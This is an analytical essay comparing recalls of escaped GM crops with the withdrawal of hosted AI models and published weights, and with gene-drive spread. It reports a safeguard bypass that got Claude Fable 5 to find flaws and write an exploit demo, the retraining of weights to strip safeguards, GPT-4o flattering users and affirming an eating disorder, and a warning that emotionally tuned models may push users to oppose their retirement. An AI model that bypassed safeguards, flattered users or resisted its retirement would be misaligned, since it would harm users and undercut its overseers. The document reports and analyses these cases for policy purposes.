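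In 2018 the grass still grew in all three counties. Scotts had reported that the number of plants in Malheur County fell by 42 per cent between 2016 and 2017, and regulators had approved another weedkiller for use all summer. A local Farm Bureau representative was cautiously optimistic about keeping the grass under control, but High Country News found nobody who believed that crews could eradicate it.

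### StarLink maize in taco shells

Maize is much easier to recall than bentgrass because it depends on farmers. Its kernels stay on the cob instead of scattering, and stray plants rarely last long in the wild. Recall becomes difficult after harvest, when grain from many farms mixes in the same trucks and silos.

StarLink was a Bt maize that Aventis sold in the United States. Regulators had approved it as animal feed but not as human food, because they worried that its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. Under that approval, farmers and grain handlers had to keep StarLink separate from maize meant for people. In 2000, tests by an outside group found traces of StarLink in taco shells.

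*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2008 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the spread and recall of StarLink maize. StarLink pollen had probably fertilised maize in neighbouring fields, and people had mixed StarLink grain with other maize during harvest, transport and storage. Food companies recalled more than 300 products. The government bought StarLink grain at a premium of 25 cents a bushel to keep it out of food, and Aventis agreed to repay the cost.

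One study estimated that StarLink cost farmers between $26 million and $288 million in revenue. Another found that it lowered the price of maize by 6.8 per cent for a year, which would be roughly $1 billion on a crop worth about $15 billion. The Department of Agriculture noted that good weather or weaker demand might also have lowered prices. The harm to health is even less certain. A scientific panel judged that the protein had a medium probability of being an allergen, but a government study of people who reported reactions could not confirm that the food had caused them.

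When the Department of Agriculture tested samples in 2006 and 2007, it found no trace of the protein. The recall therefore worked, but it may have taken as long as six years, even though officials had a test, the company was willing to pay and the plant could hardly survive on its own. Regulators have since stopped approving insecticidal crops only for animal feed, and now require developers of such crops to supply a quick test for the modified gene.

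A smaller incident in 2002 was easier to contain because the grain was all in one place. Inspectors found engineered maize growing among ordinary soybeans. The company Prodigene had designed the maize to produce a protein for pig vaccine. Before Prodigene removed it, someone harvested the soybeans and sent them to a grain store that held 500,000 bushels. The government caught the mistake before any of the grain left the store and ordered all of it destroyed.

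### LibertyLink rice after the trials

In 2006, two lines of LibertyLink rice that no company had ever sold turned up in American food supplies. Bayer had engineered them to survive its Liberty weedkiller. A research station affiliated with Louisiana State University grew one of them, LLRICE 601, between 1999 and 2001. In July 2006 Bayer told the government that it had found the line's genetic material in Cheniere, an ordinary long-grain rice that the station had grown in the same years. That December, officials in Arkansas reported that another variety, Clearfield 131, had also tested positive, and investigators traced the result to the second line, LLRICE 604.

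Plant breeders multiply a small amount of seed over several seasons before farmers can buy it, so a few stray grains at a research station can end up in fields across a whole region. The government spent a year trying to find out whether seed had mixed or pollen had spread at the Louisiana station, but couldn't. Nobody could pick the engineered rice out of a sack of Clearfield 131 grain by grain, so a recall had to cover the entire variety, and the Department of Agriculture stopped its distribution and planting.

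It handled LLRICE 601 differently, deregulating the line in November 2006, four months after Bayer's report, because it was similar to a GM rice that had already been approved. This made the remaining traces lawful in the United States but did not remove them, much as the 2017 decision ended the government's control over bentgrass that still grew in the ditches.

US approval did not bind buyers abroad. Japan banned American long-grain rice, and the European Union rejected so many shipments that its imports, which had made up as much as a tenth of American long-grain exports, effectively ended. A study for Greenpeace, which campaigns against GM crops, put the worldwide cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. The lower figure is plausible, since Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 American farmers. Yet the Food and Drug Administration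 had said shortly after each discovery that the traces posed no concern for human health.

### The NewLeaf potato

The NewLeaf potato disappeared without anyone having to find and remove it. Monsanto began selling it in the mid-1990s, with a Bt gene that protected it from the Colorado potato beetle. It never covered more than a few per cent of American potato land. A new insecticide also controlled the beetle, and around 2000 McDonald's and the large frozen-chip makers told growers they didn't want GM potatoes. Monsanto stopped selling NewLeaf in 2001, and farmers stopped planting it.

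The potato's biology made this simple. Farmers grow potatoes from tubers, which don't blow away, and the main NewLeaf variety, Russet Burbank, is largely sterile. Hard winters kill most tubers left in the ground in the northern states. The few wild potatoes in the United States grow mainly in the south-west and don't readily cross with the crop. Specialist growers produce the tubers that other farmers plant, so the supply ended when those growers stopped growing NewLeaf. No wild population like the bentgrass's is known, though nobody has searched for one nearly as hard.

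NewLeaf was also an easier case than StarLink because regulators had approved it as food. A few forgotten tubers broke no American rule, so Monsanto didn't have to find them all. Monsanto also had no commercial reason to resist a withdrawal, since its customers had already lost interest. A company would be less willing to withdraw a popular crop if the evidence of harm were disputed.

### Conditions for a successful recall

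| Crop | Survives without farmers | Wild or weedy relatives nearby | Test for the transgene | Who held the stock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentgrass | Yes, for years | Several | Yes | Scotts held the seed stock, but seed had blown away | Rarer, but still present in 2018 |
| StarLink maize | Hardly | Almost none in the maize belt | Yes | Farmers, grain stores and food companies | No trace in samples by 2006 |
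| LibertyLink rice | Seldom | Weedy red rice | Yes | Breeders, seed companies and farmers | One line approved, the other withdrawn with its host variety |
| NewLeaf potato | Seldom | None that cross readily | Yes | A limited number of seed-potato growers | Off the market in 2001 |

Bentgrass is hard to recall mainly because it can survive without farmers. An ordinary crop largely dies out once people stop planting it, but crews have to keep working just to prevent the number of bentgrass plants from rising. Related plants nearby make the recall harder, because the transgene can spread to them and nobody is looking for them.

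Recalling a crop requires a test that can detect it, but a test is far from sufficient. Bentgrass escaped control even though there was a good test for it. The test also has to be specific and sensitive enough. Between 2001 and 2004, Syngenta sold seed of an unapproved maize, Bt10, mislabelled as the approved Bt11, and farmers may have planted it on 15,000 hectares. Both kinds contain the same protein, so a test for that protein can't distinguish them. Dow found traces of another unapproved maize in its own seed and gave the government a test for it, but officials thought the test might miss the low levels they expected.

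The authorities often depended on a crop's developer for the tests needed to find it. GAO reported in 2008 that inspectors of field trials lacked the resources to develop genetic tests for routine use around the sites. If they suspected an escape, they relied on the company for a testing method and samples, which it usually provided but was not required to. GAO counted six releases of unapproved GM crops between 2000 and 2008 into food or feed supplies, or into crops meant for them. Government inspectors discovered only one.

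Regulators can judge most of these conditions before anyone plants a crop. Bentgrass was already known in 2002 to be a long-lived, wind-pollinated plant with relatives nearby. The European step-by-step principle works best if developers can still withdraw a crop after an outdoor trial, but the bentgrass trial was already a release that nobody could fully reverse.

### Persistence and harm

Efforts to remove the bentgrass failed, but High Country News called it a nuisance and not the catastrophe that some opponents of GM crops had predicted. The grass collects sediment in ditches and slows the water. Farmers feared that it would contaminate seed crops bound for Asia, but by 2018 it had caused no export problems. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith found transgenic plants around Madras every year from 2008 to 2016. They report that the transgene gives a plant no advantage unless somebody sprays glyphosate.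 It has no measurable disadvantage without the spray either, so there is little reason to expect it to die out.

Scattered plants can be expensive to control even if they are only a nuisance. If removal cost $250,000 a year, that was about $400 for each of the 624 plants Scotts counted in 2015. The comparison is rough because crews also treat plants they never count, but it suggests that most of the money is spent on searching.

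APHIS concluded that deregulating the grass would not change its effects on the environment. It compared continuing to regulate the grass with ending regulation, and the escaped plants were present in both cases. The agency also said that it had no jurisdiction over those plants, so its decision could not affect them. The comparison therefore shows only that deregulation would add little harm if Scotts kept its promise not to sell the grass, not that the escape itself was harmless.

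APHIS had better evidence from a 2014 assessment, which found that resistant and ordinary bentgrass had the same potential to be weeds. APHIS also pointed out that people could use other weedkillers or pull the plants up. Federal land managers were more worried, because they already struggled with bentgrass in natural areas and glyphosate was one of their best tools against it. When Scotts still hoped to sell the grass, the US Forest Service warned that deregulating it could harm all 175 national forests and grasslands. That warning concerned planting across the country, and the escape was far smaller. But in 2012, *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds* described the long-term effects of herbicide resistance on plant communities as "largely unknown".

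LibertyLink rice did no known harm to health or the environment and was much less able than the bentgrass to persist in the wild, but it cost Bayer and rice farmers vastly more than the bentgrass cost anyone. They lost the money because buyers refused the rice, and removing the traces later could not recover the missed sales. A release can therefore do lasting economic damage even if the organism is easy to get rid of.

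Some genetically modified plants are meant to persist in the wild. Bergeson (2026) reports in *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* that on August 28, 2026, APHIS announced it would no longer regulate an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that nearly wiped out the species. People who want to restore the chestnut to American forests hope that such trees will survive and reproduce without help, which would make them as hard to recall as the bentgrass.

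Bentgrass was highly persistent but did modest damage, largely because its new trait is useless to a wild plant that nobody sprays. Mallory-Smith worries more about a weedy plant engineered to tolerate drought, salt or heat, because that trait would help it wherever those conditions limit its competitors. Such a plant would be as hard for crews to find and remove, and each one they missed could leave more descendants than a missed bentgrass plant.

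## Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling published weights

The crews who hunted for escaped bentgrass had to find each plant before they could remove it. The developer of a hosted model can change what every user gets without finding any of them, because all their requests go to computers that the developer runs or rents.

### How a rollback works

A company that hosts a model usually keeps the weights of earlier versions. Users pick a model by name, and the company's servers match that name to a set of weights. To roll back a release, engineers load the earlier weights and send requests to them instead. Users don't have to install anything, and they can't keep the newer version. Businesses that use the API often choose a dated snapshot, which doesn't change, so that updates don't disrupt their own software. If a snapshot turns out to be faulty, the company has to withdraw it separately.

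Developers can also take milder measures, which O'Brien and colleagues say include capping the number of requests, banning certain uses or limiting how much text the model can consider at once. They recommend matching the measure to the danger, because a complete shutdown can break products that other companies have built on the model. They add that a developer may have to withdraw more than one version if it is unclear whether the previous one has the same fault.

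### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update, which the company began releasing on April 24, 2025, made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

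The fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the results it saw before the launch were mostly good. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

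The trial with a small number of users was a limited release, which is supposed to catch problems early. It failed because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measure would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. It began a full rollback on Monday, spreading it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to get it on Tuesday. The update had lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*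 reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so this recall was much larger than StarLink's, and it was also much faster.

OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the model's metrics are good, and to add a test for flattery. It also said it had learned how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It did learn this from people using the model, but it could have learned it by studying how they used the previous version.

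### Protests at GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI found it harder to retire GPT-4o altogether. When GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, most users lost access to the older model at once. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work, and 27 per cent expressed attachment to it. One user, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, said losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they show what kinds of dependence exist but not how common each kind is. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* also reported complaints on Reddit about broken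 work routines.

The second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had made newer models warmer in response to the earlier complaints. In a user base as large as ChatGPT's, 0.1 per cent could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

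Even then, a November 2024 snapshot of the model remained available through the API, as Wu (2026) found in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. But on February 17, OpenAI withdrew API access to the later version, which people had been using in ChatGPT. It never offered a dated snapshot of that version, so users who had built their work around it could not get it back.

Users' attachment to a model can make it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may influence them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI restored GPT-4o even though it had a safety reason to prefer GPT-5, which it said reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with the older model. It might have refused if GPT-4o had posed an urgent danger, so this is weak evidence of what a developer would do in an emergency.

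Withdrawal is easiest soon after release, when developers know least about a model's faults. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had many dependent users by then. They fear that companies will hesitate more as their models become part of other products. A harm that takes two years to appear would therefore be discovered when the model is much harder to withdraw.

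### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The same day, it gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order barring every foreign national from using either model.

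The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that it did so late that evening. Older Claude models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what the company considered a narrow bypass. Anthropic later reported that every other model it had tested, including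 its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it said that government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The policy expert Dean Ball called the order "simply cartoonish". Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote, in a post that Kahn quotes, that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

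While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned on July 1. Because the filter was new, the government's decision doesn't show whether the original safeguards were good enough.

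The withdrawal showed impressive control, since an order to one company removed a model from use around the world in a few hours. It was also very blunt, because an order aimed at foreigners cut off American hospitals and software firms too. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to arrange fallback systems in advance for customers who can't safely lose service. In this case, Anthropic's older models could fill part of the gap.

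### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Withdrawing a model stops further use but can't undo the effects of answers it has already given. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of criminals who used Claude to break into companies. They stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to force the provider to pay. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude but could not retrieve the data.

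Psychological harm can also last. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which covers the April update, was a response to a New York Times article about chatbot conversations that had sent people "spiraling". A rollback doesn't undo the harm to people who have already stopped taking medicine or broken with their family on a model's advice, and the developer may not know who they are.

Another company can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When an outsider does it, the copy gets only the abilities that the answers demonstrate. It doesn't get the filters that checked requests to the original, because those run on the original developer's servers.

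American companies reported several large cases of distillation in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had held another 28.8 million conversations between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. These conversations were spread across almost 25,000 accounts, an average of about 26 per account per day. A busy programmer might easily have that many, so the developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

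In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), jointly warned about large-scale distillation. They named six Chinese companies and stated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

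These accusations come from Moonshot's competitors and from a government competing with China in technology. The agencies' warning also contains at least one doubtful date. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot would have had little time. When it announced K3 in mid-July, Fable 5 had been available for three days in June and about two weeks in July. If Moonshot used Fable 5's answers, it probably did so to refine a model that had already finished most of its training.

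Developers can't easily prevent distillation while they keep selling access. The agencies recommend sharing information about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, though an honest customer mistaken for a copier would get worse answers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes a method that is harder to block, in which a company buys conversations from third parties and the developer sees only customers asking ordinary questions.

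### The LLaMA leak

No one can shut off published weights centrally, because each downloaded copy is complete and works without an internet connection. If a website deletes its copy, the others still work.

People learned how hard it is to recall weights when Meta lost control of LLaMA in 2023. Meta announced the model that February and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the files people had already saved. By mid-March, a programmer had published software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

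That month researchers at Stanford University also distilled one of OpenAI's hosted models into the smallest version of LLaMA. They used the hosted model to generate 52,000 examples and trained LLaMA on them, at a total cost of less than $600. The new model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did. The researchers soon closed their public demonstration, partly because its content filters were inadequate, but the training data and code remained online, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

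In June, two US senators criticised Meta for releasing LLaMA with so few protections. In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including businesses. No disaster has been traced to the leak, which is somewhat reassuring, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and nobody could monitor how people used it.

A leak can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers using a leaked model to learn how to bypass the filters of a stronger hosted one. The company hosting the stronger model would then have to restrict or withdraw it, despite having no part in the leak.

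### The marginal-risk debate

Many people think publication should be restricted because published weights can't be recalled and their safeguards are easy to train away. In July 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that had received OpenAI's comment, advised against restrictions for now. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to justify restricting the models of the time, but also too little to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and prepare to act.

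Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) had made the main argument for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They accepted that a developer can't withdraw published weights or monitor their use, but argued that analysts should assess marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what people could already do with hosted models, search engines and textbooks. An analyst has to identify a specific threat, examine existing risks and defences, and then assess how much the published model adds to the risk and how easily defences could adapt. Most of the earlier misuse studies they examined had skipped some of these steps.

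This is the right comparison for a single decision. Hong and colleagues made it in their trial with novices, where the control group could use the internet. Anthropic made it too in June 2026, when it objected that other models could already find the flaws in the Amazon report.

The method can miss risk that builds up over a series of decisions, though. Suppose ten developers publish one model after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 per cent compared with the one before. No single step looks alarming, but together they raise the chance by 63 per cent. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each one becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing the risk with its level on a fixed date.

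Published weights also have benefits that hosted access can't fully match. OpenAI mentioned in its comment to the NTIA that people can run the models on their own devices and adapt them to their own purposes. Outside researchers can look inside the model, test it without the developer's permission and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. Nobody can repeat an experiment on the last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI no longer offers it. The permanence of published weights is useful as well as dangerous, and the #keep4o campaigners would have had no reason to protest if they had held the weights.

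OpenAI chose to host GPT-3 in 2020 partly because it thought an API was "inherently safer", since it could adjust access if the uses turned out to be harmful. The company also had a financial reason, as it said that hosting would help pay for its research.

### Making weights safer before publication

Since developers can't correct a published model, some researchers have tried to build in safeguards that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks while training a model and rewarded it for remaining safe after each one. In their own tests, the safeguards held through thousands of steps of hostile training.

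Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) later repeated the evaluation of this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes in the attack could make them fail. A defence that passes its inventors' tests may therefore still fail against an attack they didn't try. When someone finds a new attack on a hosted model, the developer can add a filter, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The developer can't add one to copies of published weights that others have downloaded, so the original defence has to withstand every later attack.

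A more promising method is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team including researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats from the training data before training models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required and did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood.

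The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt. An attacker with a search tool might therefore get around much of the filtering. Filtering also seems better suited to specialised facts than to general skills. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses from the training data, but a model that has learned to repair software has also learned much of what it needs to attack software.

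A developer can also test the most dangerous versions of its model that other people might make. OpenAI did this before it published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had postponed the release that summer for more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking.

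They compared the result with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its High danger level in both fields. Gpt-oss did worse than o3 even after the hostile training. It did slightly better in biology than other published models but did not substantially advance what was already possible. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

This is a much better test than examining only the version a developer plans to release, and the company had recommended it to the NTIA the year before. It is like testing a crop's likely hybrids as well as the crop. But it measures the worst that one skilled team could do in 2025. People later find new ways to improve old models, so a result that justified publication then may not hold for as long as the weights exist. The moving baseline also weakens the comparison with other published models.

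### Kimi K3

By mid-2026, models with published weights had come close to the best hosted models. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot's own benchmarks generally placed its Kimi K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had just published K3's weights when Willison (2026) noted on July 27 that seven companies were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Moonshot had also released tools for running large numbers of AI agents.

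Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best generally available model until Fable 5 came out seven weeks earlier, so on these figures K3 was roughly one generation behind. Hosted models have improved since July, and the gap is now some months. The benchmarks may overstate K3's ability, since Moonshot chose them and a model trained on another model's answers can do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work. Even so, withdrawing a hosted model for safety reasons now protects people only until someone publishes comparable weights.

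Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* observed that almost anyone with a modern rack of AI chips can run the model and charge others for using it. But needing that hardware limits who can run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, and a government could order the hosts in its own country to stop. It could not easily stop a foreign host or a well-funded group with its own machines. More people will also be able to run K3 privately as hardware gets cheaper.

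### Ranking releases by how easily developers can undo them

Distillation reduces how much of a hosted release the developer can take back. In Gans's model, with the numbers used before and a 25 per cent risk of harm, the planner should release to everyone as long as it can take back at least half the release. If distillation cuts that share to a quarter, the planner should first release to two-thirds of the population. That release is worth a third as much as one the planner can fully withdraw.

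A developer may not know how reversible its release is. Meta intended to give LLaMA only to approved researchers, but a week later the weights were on a public forum. Anthropic intended to sell only hosted access to Fable 5, but some of the model's abilities may now be in Kimi K3. A cautious developer would judge a hosted release partly by what would happen if someone copied the model or stole its weights.

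Leaked weights are slightly easier to contain than published ones, because a large company is unlikely to build a product on files it has no right to use. This does little to stop criminals, who are unlikely to care about a licence. A leak may also be more dangerous in one respect, since the developer may not have tested what the model could do after people modify it.

| Type of release | What the developer can do | What remains | Example |
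|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Close a short list of known accounts | Whatever those users have already done | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Public hosted access | Roll back or shut down the model for everyone | Past harm, and people and businesses that depend on the model | GPT-4o |
| Hosted access with distillation | Shut down the original | Some of its abilities, in a model that someone else controls | Claude Fable 5, if the US agencies are right about Kimi K3 |
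| Leaked weights | Ask websites to remove copies and take legal action against known users | Private copies, and models that people have built from them | LLaMA |
| Published weights | Stop offering the download and publish a safer successor | All copies, usually with a licence to keep using them | gpt-oss, Kimi K3 |

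## Self-replication and the limits of a small trial

Model weights multiply only when someone or something copies them, but plants and mosquitoes reproduce on their own. A small trial of some organisms can therefore grow into a large release after the trial ends.

### When a transgene spreads

A population grows if each member leaves more than one successor on average, which is why crews in Oregon had to destroy so much bentgrass every year to keep its population level. A transgene can also spread through a population that isn't growing, if its carriers leave more successors than other members do.

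Suppose a carrier leaves w successors for every one that a non-carrier leaves. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by w. If a transgene starts in 1 per cent of the population, its share changes like this:

| Effect on the carrier | w | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 1.1 | 2.6% | 54% | 99% |
| Does nothing | 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
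| Costs | 0.9 | 0.35% | 0.005% | Under one in a million |

These figures leave out chance, which can remove even a helpful gene while it is rare. Most crop transgenes either do little for a wild plant or reduce its fitness, because wild plants rarely need the traits that farmers want. For the escaped bentgrass, w is about 1 until somebody sprays glyphosate, which makes it far higher.

A transgene that lowers a plant's fitness becomes rarer in the wild after a trial ends, but commercial planting keeps adding more of it. If pollen from crops replaces 1 per cent of a wild population's genes in each generation, a transgene with relative fitness w = 0.9 settles at a share of about 10 per cent. That takes many generations, so a trial of two or three seasons wouldn't show it.

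### How a gene drive works

An ordinary gene on one of an animal's two matching chromosomes has an even chance of reaching each of its offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, so it can spread even if it costs its carrier something. Some drives occur in nature. Researchers build new ones with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, and Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, explain how these work:

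1. Researchers insert a package into one chromosome. It contains the CRISPR components and often a useful gene as well.
2. The animal mates with a wild one, and their offspring inherit one chromosome with the package and one without.
3. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching place.
4. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the other chromosome, package included. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the next generation inherits it.

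Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends without copying anything. This usually leaves a small mutation that CRISPR no longer recognises, and the chromosome becomes resistant to the drive.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, state the condition for a rare drive to spread. Let P be the chance that the cell copies the drive, and f the carrier's fitness compared with a wild animal's. In a stable population the average animal has two surviving offspring. An ordinary gene reaches one of them on average, and a drive reaches 1 + P. The drive therefore spreads if

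f(1 + P) > 1.

When P = 0, this is the rule for an ordinary transgene. The drives reported by then had values of P between 0.37 and 0.99, so they could spread even if they reduced their carriers' fitness by about 27 to 50 per cent, depending on P.

If P is 0.5 and the drive reduces its carriers' fitness by 10 per cent, the number of carriers grows by 35 per cent a generation while they are rare. One carrier in 10,000 becomes one in 500 after ten generations, and about 4 per cent of the population after 20. Malaria mosquitoes can have ten or more generations a year, so 20 generations might take two years. In that time, an ordinary transgene that reduced fitness equally would fall to an eighth of its starting share.

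### Why ten animals may be enough

A handful of released animals might all die before they mate, so Noble and colleagues also ran simulations that included chance. They tested whether resistance would stop an escaped drive, as was commonly hoped. In a population of 500, with P at 0.5 and a drive that reduced fitness by 10 per cent, releasing ten animals almost guaranteed that the drive would take hold. The results were similar in larger populations. Resistance kept the drive from reaching every animal, but only after it had spread widely. After a release of 15 animals, the drive's average peak stayed below 10 per cent only if more than half the population was resistant at the start.

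They then linked five populations of 100 animals each. When one animal moved between populations every two generations on average, the drive almost always escaped from the first population. These results are somewhat weaker for species with large broods, because a few lucky parents produce much of the next generation. By Noble and colleagues' conversion for a malaria mosquito, releasing about 70 mosquitoes would be equivalent to releasing ten animals in the basic model, and 70 is still a tiny number for a field trial.

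All of this comes from simulations, and nobody has tested it in the wild. It also concerns drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses a population, for example by making females infertile, might wipe out the local animals and itself before any carrier leaves. Noble and colleagues still advise caution with suppression drives until someone has explicitly modelled their invasiveness.

People may also spread a drive deliberately. New Zealand wants to eliminate its rats, and Kevin Esvelt, who worked on both papers, once listed conservation among the uses of CRISPR drives, which he now calls a mistake. Esvelt and Gemmell point out that somebody smuggled a rabbit-killing virus into New Zealand to protect farm incomes. Rats cost the United States an estimated $19 billion a year, so somebody would have a strong motive to bring infertility-spreading rats into the country.

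In 2016 the US National Academies published *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, which found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms but endorsed highly controlled field trials. If Noble and colleagues are right, such a trial could itself amount to a release. Esvelt and Gemmell wrote that a safe field trial of a self-propagating drive is "likely to be an oxymoron". The WHO partly recognises this by advising researchers to replace separate trial phases with expanding releases, but its advice doesn't give them a way to stop the expansion.

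### What a trial is worth if it can't stay small

Staged release depends on people being able to decline the next step. Gans did not consider a release that grows by itself, so what follows extends his model and is not one of his results. In the earlier example, with a 25 per cent risk of harm, a tiny trial that revealed everything was worth almost 0.675, because the planner could still decide about everyone else. Now suppose that any first release, however small, becomes full adoption. The planner learns just as much but has nothing left to decide. The value is

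(1 + δ)(b − μd),

the same as releasing to everyone and never looking at the results. With b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.25, it is 1.9 × 0 = 0. At a 20 per cent risk the trial is worth 0.38, but all of that is the average benefit of the technology and none of it comes from learning.

Laboratory work becomes more attractive by comparison. At a 25 per cent risk, waiting is better than such a trial if the laboratory has any chance of finding the harm. At a 20 per cent risk, waiting is better only if the laboratory would find the harm at least 37 per cent of the time. For an irreversible release that stays the size the planner chose, that threshold is 47 per cent.

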